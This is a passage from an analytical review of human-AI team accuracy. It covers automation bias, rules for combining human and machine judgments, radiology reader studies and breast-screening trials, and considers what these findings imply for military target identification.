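| Reported automation bias | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Reported algorithm aversion | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Automation bias when the advice was wrong (regression) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Share of contradicting wrong advice accepted (estimate) | 10% | 35% |
| Share of contradicting right advice rejected (estimate) | 51% | 80% |

On these estimates, the cadets were better at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. But this result depends heavily on the accuracy assumed for participants' first answers. The practice rounds had no time limit, so both groups may have done worse in the real rounds. If everyone's first answers had been right only half the time, both groups would have rejected roughly 80% of the correct advice that contradicted them. We therefore can't tell from the equal 45% figures whether cadets and civilians were equally averse to the AI.

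Kahn and colleagues also found that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. Most of that gap probably comes from counting agreement as aversion, at least for the cadets. The cadets accepted wrong advice 20 times and, by the estimate above, rejected valid corrections about 30 times, not 229.

### Why the cadets may have done better

Training is only one possible explanation for the cadets' lower automation bias. The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and lived in nine countries. They also scored 52% during practice on a question with two possible answers, which is barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses little by switching to the AI's answer, so some of the civilians' automation bias may reflect a lack of skill or effort more than excessive faith in machines.

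The cadets' advantage remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and trust in AI. However, a practice score based on only five aircraft is a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment is probably incomplete. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove that training caused the difference. They suggest repeating the experiment with sergeants and experienced officers, who may respond differently from cadets.

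The paper also describes the cadets as better calibrated, because they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey said the adviser was extensively tested. The younger civilians hardly responded to the description. Paying attention to test results is useful if the results are true, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets gained nothing by distinguishing between them. An officer would be in the same position if a supplier exaggerated a system's testing.

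### What a coin-flip adviser can show

The experiment had no machine-alone arm, but the AI was designed to be right about half the time. Its advice therefore contained no information, and participants would have done best to ignore it. If half the advice was right, the cadets used it to correct about 29 wrong answers and changed about 20 right answers to wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The civilians corrected about 78 answers and spoiled about 143, which made them about four percentage points less accurate with the advice than without it.

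An army would not knowingly buy a target recognition system that was wrong half the time. If the AI were instead right 95% of the time, its errors were unrelated to the cadets', and the cadets responded to contradiction as estimated above, their accuracy would rise from 77% working alone to about 87%. That is a large gain, but still 8 points below the AI's accuracy. The civilians would reach only about 60%.

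People might learn to trust a better system more. Each participant had only ten aircraft to identify, and the survey gave feedback on accuracy only in the practice rounds, so participants had little chance to learn how accurate the advice was. Feedback in war is also often late or missing, because nobody inspects what was hit.

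## Combining human and machine judgments by formula or by referral

In most of the experiments so far, people saw the machine's answer before deciding what to do. Another method is to record the two answers separately and combine them with a fixed rule. For example, an analyst and a program could each rate how sure they are that a vehicle is a launcher, without seeing the other's rating, and the system could average the two. The analyst then can't be misled by wrong advice or dismiss correct advice. But a bad rule can give too much weight to the less accurate judge.

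### Averaging scores

The best-known demonstration comes from face identification. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018), a study led from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested 57 forensic examiners on 20 pairs of photographs. The examiners judged whether each pair showed the same person, on a scale from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). They had three months and could use their usual laboratory tools. Four algorithms developed between 2015 and 2017 also gave each pair a similarity score. The researchers rescaled these scores to the examiners' range and averaged each one with a single examiner's rating.

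The median examiner had an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, and the best algorithm had 0.96. Averaging one examiner's judgments with that algorithm's gave a median of 1.0, the score when every same-person pair is rated above every different-person pair. This combination was significantly better than averaging two examiners. Averaging an examiner with the oldest algorithm, which was about as accurate as an untrained student (0.68), did not improve on the examiner alone.

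The test was very small, with only 12 same-person and 8 different-person pairs. Matching each same-person pair against each different-person pair gives 96 comparisons, so an area of 0.96 means that about four were in the wrong order. One badly scored pair of photographs could account for all four. The researchers also picked pairs that were hard for people and for older algorithms, including eight from a set on which older algorithms had failed systematically. The study is good evidence that averaging can beat both members, but it doesn't show whether examiners would improve a current algorithm.

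A follow-up, *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025), tested 73 people, from students to professional examiners, on 84 pairs. Averaging a person's judgments with the machine's helped most when the two were about equally accurate. It could still improve on the machine alone when the person's area under the ROC curve was up to 0.092 lower than the machine's. Beyond that gap, averaging with most people gave worse results than the machine alone. The limit corresponds to a person with about 65% of the machine's discriminability (d′). If errors were independent, equal weighting should help down to 41%, so the people and the machine probably made some of the same errors.

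The researchers then averaged the machine only with people inside the limit and used the machine alone for the rest. This did better than using the machine alone for everyone or averaging it with everyone. They had found the limit using the same data, so the gain may be smaller with new people. An army using this rule would have to test each operator first, and might have to tell some of them that their ratings no longer count.

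### Weighting judges by past accuracy

A more flexible rule gives each judge a weight based on past accuracy. Zöller, Berger and colleagues tested such a rule in *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (2024). They combined 40,762 diagnoses by doctors with those of five language models on 2,133 written case descriptions. Each doctor or model could rank several possible diagnoses. The first received the judge's full weight, the second half of it, and the third one-third. The researchers set the weights using some of the cases and tested the method on the rest.

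Mixed groups of doctors and models outperformed groups of only doctors or only models. Adding even one doctor to a group of models improved the results, although the five models together did better than 85% of the doctors. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, but an individual doctor had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. The models were GPT-4 and others of its generation, so doctors presumably add less to current ones.

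The result may also transfer poorly to target identification. With hundreds of possible diagnoses, two judges who are both wrong will often give different answers, so agreement is strong evidence that they are right. If the only options are "target" and "not a target", two judges who are both wrong always agree, so agreement is weaker evidence. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* notes that the advantage holds particularly for open-ended questions rather than yes-or-no decisions. It also cautions that the study used written cases, not real patients.

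### Majority voting

One person and one machine can't form a majority when they disagree, so voting needs a third judge. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose accepting the answer when the person and the machine agree, and calling in a second person to decide when they don't.

Suppose each person is right with probability p, the machine with probability m, and all errors are independent. The accuracy of the vote is then

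p² + 2mp(1 − p)

If the people are 80% accurate and the machine is 92% accurate, the vote is right 93.4% of the time. In the earlier example with the same two scores, an operator's overrides lowered the team's accuracy to 88%. The vote requires a second person to look at about a quarter of the objects.

The vote's advantage disappears as the machine improves. A person who is 80% accurate has 4 to 1 odds of being right, so two such people who agree against the machine have combined odds of 16 to 1. A machine that is more than about 94% accurate has better odds than that, so the vote does worse than the machine alone. Errors that people and machines share lower that 94% limit. Berger and colleagues show that when all the errors are strongly correlated and the machine is better than the people, the vote never beats the machine.

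### Why a perfect selector is out of reach

Researchers often estimate a team's potential by measuring how often at least one member is right. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, did this with small photographs in ten categories, such as ships, frogs and trucks. One human annotator classified about 82% of them correctly, and one machine about 85%. A perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either gives it, would have scored 96%.

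No real team can count on 96%, because the selector would need to know the right answer to choose between the two. Lucky guesses also inflate the figure. If two people answer yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, each is right half the time, but a perfect selector choosing between their answers would be right 75% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also tried a rule that anyone could use, which kept the machine's answer when its confidence was above 0.6 and otherwise used the person's. The rule scored 90% and achieved about half of the possible gain. With their best machine, which was 90% accurate alone, it gained 2.7 points out of a possible 7.3. They seem to have chosen the threshold using the test images, so the rule might do slightly worse on new ones. They had trained the machines on labels full of human mistakes. Machines trained on clean labels are nearly perfect at this task, so a person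 would have very little to correct.

### Setting a referral threshold

The 0.6 rule is a form of referral. As with overrides, referral improves accuracy only if the person is right more often than the machine on the objects that reach the person. Suppose a machine is 98% accurate on 800 objects it is confident about and 68% accurate on 200 others, for an overall accuracy of 92%. If a person judges the 200 instead and is right about 80% of them, overall accuracy rises to 94.4%. But if those objects are also hard for people, and the person is right about only 65% of them, it falls to 91.4%.

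Referral suits the task in Liu and colleagues' data well, because as the machine became less confident, the person's accuracy fell only about a ninth as fast as the machine's. Other tasks are less favourable. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022), a machine labelled the images it was confident about, and members of the public accepted or rejected its labels on the rest. With a standard image classifier, this raised accuracy from 86.1% to 88.6% on everyday objects, but only from 87.4% to 87.5% on bird species, which few people can tell apart when they look similar. Referring armoured vehicles to an operator who can't distinguish the models would probably help as little.

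Developers can also use past cases to train a rule that predicts when the person tends to do better than the machine. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2023) describes one such system, CoDoC, which Google researchers built for medical images. It decides whether to use a diagnostic model's answer or defer to clinicians. On British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual two readers and an arbitrator, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. It also outperformed the diagnostic model alone. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as hypothetical. The researchers applied the rule to existing scans, so the results don't show how clinicians would behave if they received only the cases the system deferred to them.

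### Referral according to workload

The more objects a system refers, the less time the operator has for each. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) presents a referral rule that accounts for this and tests it on a simulated radar screen. Participants clicked on moving dots to see details such as speed, altitude and response to an identification signal, then followed a decision tree to label each dot hostile or non-hostile. Following the tree perfectly gave a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 4.6%.

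In the first experiment, 18 people handled 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects in each two-minute round, which showed how their error rates changed with workload. The rule uses these rates to estimate how many penalty points each referral would avoid. The penalty was 12 points for a miss and 8 for a false alarm. If the machine estimates a 50% chance that an object is hostile, its best guess loses 4 points on average, while a person following the tree perfectly would lose about 1. At a 2% chance, the machine would lose 0.24 points and the person 0.39, so the machine should keep the object. The rule repeats this calculation for each possible workload and chooses the set of referrals with the lowest total penalty.

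In the second experiment, 14 other people worked on objects from 12 batches of 30, each batch once under the workload-based rule and once under a "blind" rule that referred seven objects at random. The workload-based rule had a significantly lower average cost. In computer simulations, always referring the same number of objects did almost as well, as long as the system chose the right ones. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing which objects to refer, and an army could keep operators' workload steady with little loss of performance.

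Random referral is an easy rule to beat, though, and the experiment did not compare the team with the machine alone. The researchers gave the machine a simpler decision tree, with a hit rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 18%, so that people would outperform it when their workload was low. They also excluded participants who finished less than 55% of their objects, including 10 of the 28 in the first experiment, although real operators who fall behind would still be on duty.

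### Confident errors and random audits

The main objection to referral is that confident errors never reach the operator. In the example above, 16 of the 800 confident answers are wrong. If an enemy finds a disguise that the software confidently misreads, that number could rise sharply while the referral queue looks the same. Averaging has a milder version of this problem, because a very confident machine outweighs a doubtful person. Voting handles it better because the first person judges every object, so a confident error can show up as a disagreement.

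A defender of referral can reply that random audits would measure the problem. The system would send people a random sample of the objects it was confident about, without showing them its answers. If 2% of the confident answers are wrong, an audit of 300 objects should find about 6 errors, and at 5% it should find about 15. A sample of 300 is enough to notice a large change, but estimating a 2% rate to within half a point would take about 3,000 objects.

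The auditor also has to be much more accurate than an ordinary operator. Assuming independent errors and two possible answers, a person who is 80% accurate would disagree with the machine on about 21% of the sample, and the machine would be right in over 90% of those disagreements. The audit would then mostly measure the person's mistakes. A useful audit needs better evidence, such as a second sensor, a longer look or an inspection on the ground, and such evidence is often unavailable in war.

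Audits therefore seem a good answer to the objection that nobody would know how often the machine is confidently wrong, at least for common errors in stable conditions. They are a weak answer to the objection that those errors go uncorrected, since auditing 3% of the confident cases leaves the other 97% unchanged. Last month's audit also can't measure how often the machine is fooled by a decoy that first appears today.

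### How much accuracy the combining rule can recover

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared voting with showing people the machine's advice, using ten existing sets of yes-or-no judgments on subjects including skin cancer, deepfake videos and rearrest. They simulated the vote from answers people had given without help. In all ten sets, the vote was more accurate than people who saw the machine's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. Part of that gain comes from extra labour, because the vote needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

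Their pooled figures also show where ordinary teams lose accuracy. The person and the machine disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the machine was right in 21 of those. When the machine's advice contradicted them, people adopted it only 34% of the time if it was right, but resisted it 80% of the time if it was wrong. The second person in the vote sided with the machine in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but against it in only 47% where it was wrong. The table applies these rates to the 34 disagreements.

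| How the team settles disagreements | Correct answers out of 34 |
|---|---|
| The person's first answer stands | 13 |
| The person sees the machine's answer and chooses | 17.5 |
| A second person breaks the tie | 21 |
| The machine's answer stands | 21 |
| A perfect selector chooses | 34 |

On these averages, ordinary teams are about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the machine alone, and all of that loss comes from how they settle disagreements. Voting recovers the loss, but so would always following the machine. Gaining the other 13 points would require knowing whether the person or the machine is right, and the second person was no better than chance at catching the machine's errors. Results differed between tasks, and the vote beat the machine in some of the ten sets.

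A better rule for combining judgments can improve a team's accuracy more when people and machines make unrelated errors. In Bartlett and McCarley's coloured-dot experiments, where the aid's errors were independent of the participants', ideal weighting would have added about six points to the team's accuracy. An army can choose the combining rule, but it has much less control over whether its analysts and software mistake the same lorries for launchers.

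## Clinical reader studies: doctor with algorithm against algorithm alone

Medical researchers have often tested trained professionals, an algorithm, and the two together on the same cases. Most of these tests are reader studies, in which doctors look at old scans whose diagnoses are already known, sometimes with the algorithm's output and sometimes without. Researchers also score the algorithm's own answers on those scans to measure how well it does alone.

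### How a reader study works

A study can have each doctor read different scans with and without the algorithm, or the same scans both ways. Using the same scans makes the comparison more precise because the scans are equally difficult in both conditions. But a doctor who remembers the algorithm's output is no longer unaided, so researchers usually leave weeks between the two readings. In some studies the doctor reads each scan alone and then again with the algorithm, so any improvement may come partly from the second look.

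The researchers also need correct answers. A biopsy can settle whether a lump is cancer, but doctors order one only when they suspect something, so a patient whose cancer everyone missed would count as healthy. Following patients for a year or two catches some of these missed cancers. Many findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, so researchers ask a panel of experts, and "accuracy" then means agreement with the panel.

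### 227 radiologists and a chest X-ray algorithm

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read the X-rays of 324 past Stanford patients. The algorithm, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gave a probability for each possible finding. Radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with CheXpert's probabilities, with the patient's history (doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results), or with both. CheXpert did not use the history.

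The experiment combined three designs. In the largest, 159 radiologists saw each patient only once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, and 35 read 50 patients first without the algorithm and then with it. Before starting, the radiologists saw 50 example cases and figures on CheXpert's accuracy. Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai hospital supplied the correct answers, using both the X-ray and the patient's history.

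The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and middle of the chest. The table shows the average gap between the probability a radiologist gave for a finding and the panel's answer, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| What the radiologist saw | Average gap from the panel |
|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.226 |
| X-ray and algorithm | 0.229 |
| X-ray and history | 0.217 |
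| X-ray, history and algorithm | 0.221 |

CheXpert alone had an area under the ROC curve of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Yet its advice did not bring the radiologists' assessments closer to the panel's on average, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 2%. The radiologists did take the advice into account, since their probabilities moved about 18% closer to CheXpert's. Readings with the advice took about 4% longer. Seeing the patient's history, by contrast, narrowed the gap between the radiologists and the panel by 4%.

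A statistical formula that combined the radiologists' unaided judgments with CheXpert's reached 0.88. The radiologists therefore had information that could have improved on the algorithm, but the team lost it when combining the two sets of judgments.

### How much depends on the panel

The algorithm's lead over the radiologists depends partly on who defines the right answer. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel with the average judgment of the other participants who had seen the history, CheXpert beat only 43% of the radiologists instead of 78%. That standard probably overstates the radiologists' accuracy, because it counts any mistake they tend to share as correct. The lead also varied by finding. Judged by the panel, CheXpert beat 89% of radiologists at spotting a partly collapsed lung, but only 43% at spotting air around the lung.

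The benefit of the history is less certain than the table suggests. The panel had read the same notes, and the history gave no benefit when measured against a standard set by participants who saw only the X-ray. Some of the 4% may therefore reflect the notes' influence on both the panel and the readers. A weapons test would have the same problem if analysts used the operator's own intelligence reports to determine the correct answers.

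The disappointing effect of the algorithm's advice holds up better. Across five alternative standards, it ranged from about 3% better to 9% worse.

### Why good advice did not help

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model to the readings of radiologists who had seen the same patients with and without the algorithm. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability, because independent pieces of evidence simply add up on that scale:

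log-odds after advice = 0.26 × algorithm's evidence + 0.88 × radiologist's own log-odds

The algorithm's evidence is its log-odds minus the log-odds of the base rate. If the radiologist and the algorithm were independent sources, both weights should be 1. Suppose a finding has a base rate of 15%, the radiologist puts it at 30%, and the algorithm's estimate is 60%. Independent evidence would justify 78%, but the model predicts that the radiologist will say 45%.

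Underweighting the algorithm's advice can't by itself explain the radiologists' results. A radiologist who gives good advice too little weight benefits less from it but still does no worse than without it. With the advice, the radiologists did worse on cases where the algorithm's prediction was uncertain, and better where it gave a confident prediction that a finding was absent.

In the best-fitting model, radiologists make a second mistake by treating the algorithm's evidence as independent of their own, although both judgments come from the same X-ray. Amin and colleagues analyse this mistake, called correlation neglect. Suppose a shadow makes a radiologist 40% sure of a finding, and the algorithm gives it a 30% chance. Since 30% is twice the base rate, the radiologist takes it as fresh support and, by the fitted weights, goes up to 47%. But the algorithm's lower estimate was based on the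 same shadow, so the radiologist should probably have gone down. When the algorithm's score was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas someone who allowed for the overlap would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that double-counting moved radiologists' assessments in the wrong direction in 22% of readings. In those readings, the algorithm's advice widened the gap between their assessments and the panel's by 0.042. It narrowed the gap by 0.095 in the 25% of readings where double-counting should have done no harm, and widened it by 0.032 in the rest, where radiologists may have adjusted too much. Across all readings, the gains and losses nearly cancel.

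That split may exaggerate both the gains and the losses because it sorts cases partly by the radiologist's unaided reading. An unusually good or bad first reading tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, with or without advice. The results grouped by the algorithm's confidence don't have this weakness.

### Which cases to automate

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray for lung cloudiness, given the algorithm's score. They valued a reading at $10 and inferred from the radiologists' choices that a miss is about twice as bad as a false alarm. If a miss costs less than $100, the algorithm should decide nearly every case. If misses are very costly, radiologists should be involved in about 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the algorithm's answer. Even where the algorithm's advice helped the radiologists, the algorithm alone did better.

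This policy was calculated from existing readings, and radiologists who know they are getting only the difficult cases might read them differently. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested that kind of division directly, though with members of the public checking factual statements and with GPT-4o as the AI. The researchers used data from 1,501 people to work out the best policy, then tried five policies on about 2,000 others.

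| Who decides | Share correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People who see one of three AI signals | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest alone | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

The AI counted as confident when it gave a statement a below 33% or above 69% chance of being true (the cut-offs were slightly different when people didn't see its probability). Dividing the cases between people and the AI beat the AI alone by 1.6 points. Showing people the AI's probability on their share of the cases added almost nothing.

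The people could search the web and the AI couldn't, an advantage that a target reviewer may lack. The gain also shrinks with a better AI. The researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best policy would still send people some statements, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

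An average can hide what happens when the algorithm is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists. The 27 participants rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from AI. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that correct ratings fell significantly in all three groups when the suggestion was wrong, though experience gave some protection. Determining how many of these errors the suggestions caused would require unaided readings of the same mammograms.

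Missing alerts can also mislead readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median reader's hit rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag a cancer. Eye-tracking showed that readers also spent less time looking at those cancers. This is a serious problem for teams that rely on the human to find what the machine overlooks.

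In a news item from RSNA, the radiology society that published his study, Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable. These measures seem sensible, but the radiologists in the chest X-ray study had the probabilities and some training, and still didn't improve on average.

### Why some radiologists gain and others lose

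About 48% of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did come closer to the panel's assessments when they used the algorithm. An army would want to know in advance which of its operators would benefit in the same way.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for what predicted who benefited from the algorithm among 140 of the participants. Without the algorithm, the radiologists' average errors ranged from 6 to 14 points on a 100-point probability scale. The algorithm's effect on those averages ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4. None of years of experience, specialising in chest radiology or having used AI tools predicted who benefited. The algorithm's error on the case mattered more, and radiologists gained less from its help when that error was larger.

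Unaided skill was not a reliable predictor either. A radiologist who reads a scan badly by chance will probably do better the next time, whatever the algorithm's output. If the same reading is used to measure both skill and improvement, weak readers will therefore seem to gain most. Yu and colleagues found this false pattern, and it disappeared when they measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. A military trial that reports large gains for its weakest operators could easily contain the same mistake.

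Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists and added a measure of calibration, the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, the better calibrated gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of calibration. This makes sense, because people who know when they are likely to be wrong have a better idea of when to take advice. Less accurate radiologists also gained more than equally well calibrated colleagues who were more accurate.

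Calibration is still a weak basis for choosing operators. The result lost statistical significance under some reasonable variations, such as a finer measure of calibration. Accuracy is also a crude outcome measure. Radiologists averaged 90.1% unaided and 90.6% with the algorithm, but only about 6% of the possible findings were present, so always answering "absent" would have scored about 94%.

Algorithms also do not reliably bring junior doctors up to the level of senior ones. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that junior doctors using AI did worse than senior doctors using it, after adjusting for the type of scan. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), which pools studies of three-dimensional mammograms, found no significant improvement with AI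 for either group.

### Doctors using language models

The gap between machine and team was even wider with language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through complex written cases using either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. Experts who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

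Because the sample was small, the true effect on doctors' scores could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, and GPT-4's lead over the unaided doctors could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test these explanations. The cause matters because training could easily improve doctors' prompts but might not stop them from dismissing correct suggestions.

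Doctors gained more in a second trial by much the same team, which tested decisions about how to treat patients (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*). *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, puts the benefit of GPT-4 in that trial of 92 doctors at 6.5 points. Doctors using GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case, which may explain some of the gain. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit for students too.

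Other researchers have changed the model and the way doctors use it. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), 53 participants worked on kidney cases with a newer reasoning model in a feedback workflow, and 44 worked without AI. This comparison measures only how much the AI helps participants, and models working alone keep scoring higher. Doctors can clearly gain from a language model on some tasks, but it is much less clear that doctors with a model now perform as well as the model alone.

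### Where the team beat the algorithm

Some clinical teams do beat their algorithm, including three described in earlier sections: Google's CoDoC system, which sent some scans to clinicians; the mixed groups of doctors and language models; and the colitis readings, which were one of three successes among seven sets of clinical data.

In the first two, the doctor gave a judgment without seeing the machine's answer, and a rule set how much that judgment counted. Dividing up the fact-checking statements worked for a similar reason. The colitis doctors saw the machine's answers but changed relatively few of the correct ones.

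The chest X-ray data support the same conclusion. Where CheXpert's score was uncertain, unaided radiologists did better than CheXpert, and seeing the score made them worse. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) proposes a method for identifying the groups of X-rays on which radiologists probably add something to leading algorithms. The method doesn't rely on the algorithm's confidence alone.

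The CoDoC and mixed-group results come from recombining old readings. In the fact-checking experiment, people actually worked under each policy, and the results came close to the predictions.

### What carries over to target identification

Image analysts, like radiologists, are trained to search cluttered pictures for something that is usually absent, so they seem likely to make the same two mistakes that Agarwal and colleagues found in radiologists. Double-counting seems especially likely because an analyst who checks a target proposal often looks at the same image as the software. An army should probably give reviewers information the software lacks before working on how to display the software's confidence.

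The numbers apply less well to target identification. The two main chest findings were present in about 15% of cases, whereas targets might make up 1% or less of the objects a surveillance flight encounters. The radiologists had no time limit and took an average of 2.8 minutes per patient. At that speed, reviewing the 288 proposals in the earlier example would take more than 13 hours. Reviewers with less time would probably be less accurate, and perhaps more inclined to accept the machine's proposals.

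Other differences could make a human reviewer more valuable in war. The researchers excluded poor-quality X-rays, but a targeting system has to cope with smoke, dust and damaged sensors. An enemy can also try to make targeting software confidently wrong, a problem that disease doesn't pose for CheXpert. Letting a confident algorithm decide is therefore riskier in war than in a hospital.

The radiologists also knew that their answers would not affect any patient. This may matter less than it seems for unaided reading, because their unaided accuracy was about the same as that of the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the patients. A chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference. But neither result shows how people treat a machine's advice when a mistake could kill someone, or after they have worked with it for long. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham,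 Tan and Zentefis, 2026) found that radiologists in one hospital system at first rejected 30% of the blood clots an AI flagged in the lungs, but only 12% by the second year.

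## Screening programmes and clinics that use the algorithm

Several European breast-screening programmes have let radiologists use an algorithm on new patients, rather than only on old scans in reader studies. These programmes find cancer in about 5 or 6 of every 1,000 women, a far lower base rate than the 15% in the chest X-ray experiment.

In standard screening in Sweden and Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram. If either sees something suspicious, a small group of radiologists discusses it and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. A recall that finds cancer is like a hit, and any other recall is like a false alarm. Some misses show up later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal result and the next screening round.

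### Radiologists with and without the algorithm

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists decided whom to recall.

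*Augmentation or erosion?* gives detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% with AI support and 2.0% without. The software reduced their reading workload by 44%.

The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). The hit rate was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That difference could be due to chance, since the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper end of that range was just within the 20% increase the researchers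 had decided in advance to tolerate.

The higher hit rate probably overstates the benefit. Based on the published percentages, radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI support and 262 without, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings (interval cancers). The other 65 may include slow-growing tumours that standard screening would have found in a later round, tumours that would never have caused harm, and some chance variation. Because all of these count as successes in the hit rate, interval cancers are the safer measure. They suggest that AI-supported reading was at least roughly as good as standard reading, with far less work.

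The German PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each chose whether to use viewing software with AI. The AI tagged about 57% of mammograms as "normal". It also alerted radiologists if they saw nothing suspicious in one of the 1.5% of mammograms it rated most suspicious. A conference that included both readers and a head radiologist made the recall decisions.

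At least one radiologist used the AI viewer for 260,739 of the women. The detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with the AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 and 38.3 respectively. These figures include a large statistical correction, because some radiologists used the AI viewer for mammograms tagged normal and switched to other software for the rest. Before the correction, the recall rate was higher with the AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues ran several checks that support the correction, but MASAI is still better evidence that AI support increases detection.

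### Why these trials can't show whether the human helps the machine

MASAI and PRAIM both show augmentation, since the team found more cancers than people alone. But radiologists read every mammogram in both studies, so the results can't show whether the team did better than the algorithm would have alone. If the software in MASAI had made the recall decisions itself, its hit rate at the same recall rate could have been above or below 80.5%.

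Programmes design trials this way because they need to know whether to change their current practice of using two radiologists. A trial group without radiologists would also raise questions of medical responsibility and public acceptance.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), a Norwegian study of old mammograms, partly shows how the MASAI software performs alone. In that study, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. But the 44% cut in workload implies that roughly one woman in ten got the top score in MASAI. Recalling all of them would mean about five times as many recalls as the radiologists made.

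A newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but still to only 44.5% of the interval cancers. The software had therefore improved mainly on cancers that radiologists were already finding. Some interval cancers may not be visible on the earlier mammogram, in which case neither better software nor a better reader would find them.

### The algorithm as the only first reader

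The ScreenTrustCAD study in Stockholm, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), came closer to testing the algorithm without a human. Two radiologists and an algorithm independently assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. They could see the algorithm's score and markings. The researchers could then count how many women each combination of first readers would have led to being recalled, and how many cancers each would have detected.

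| First readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found | Recalls without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 | 1,379 |
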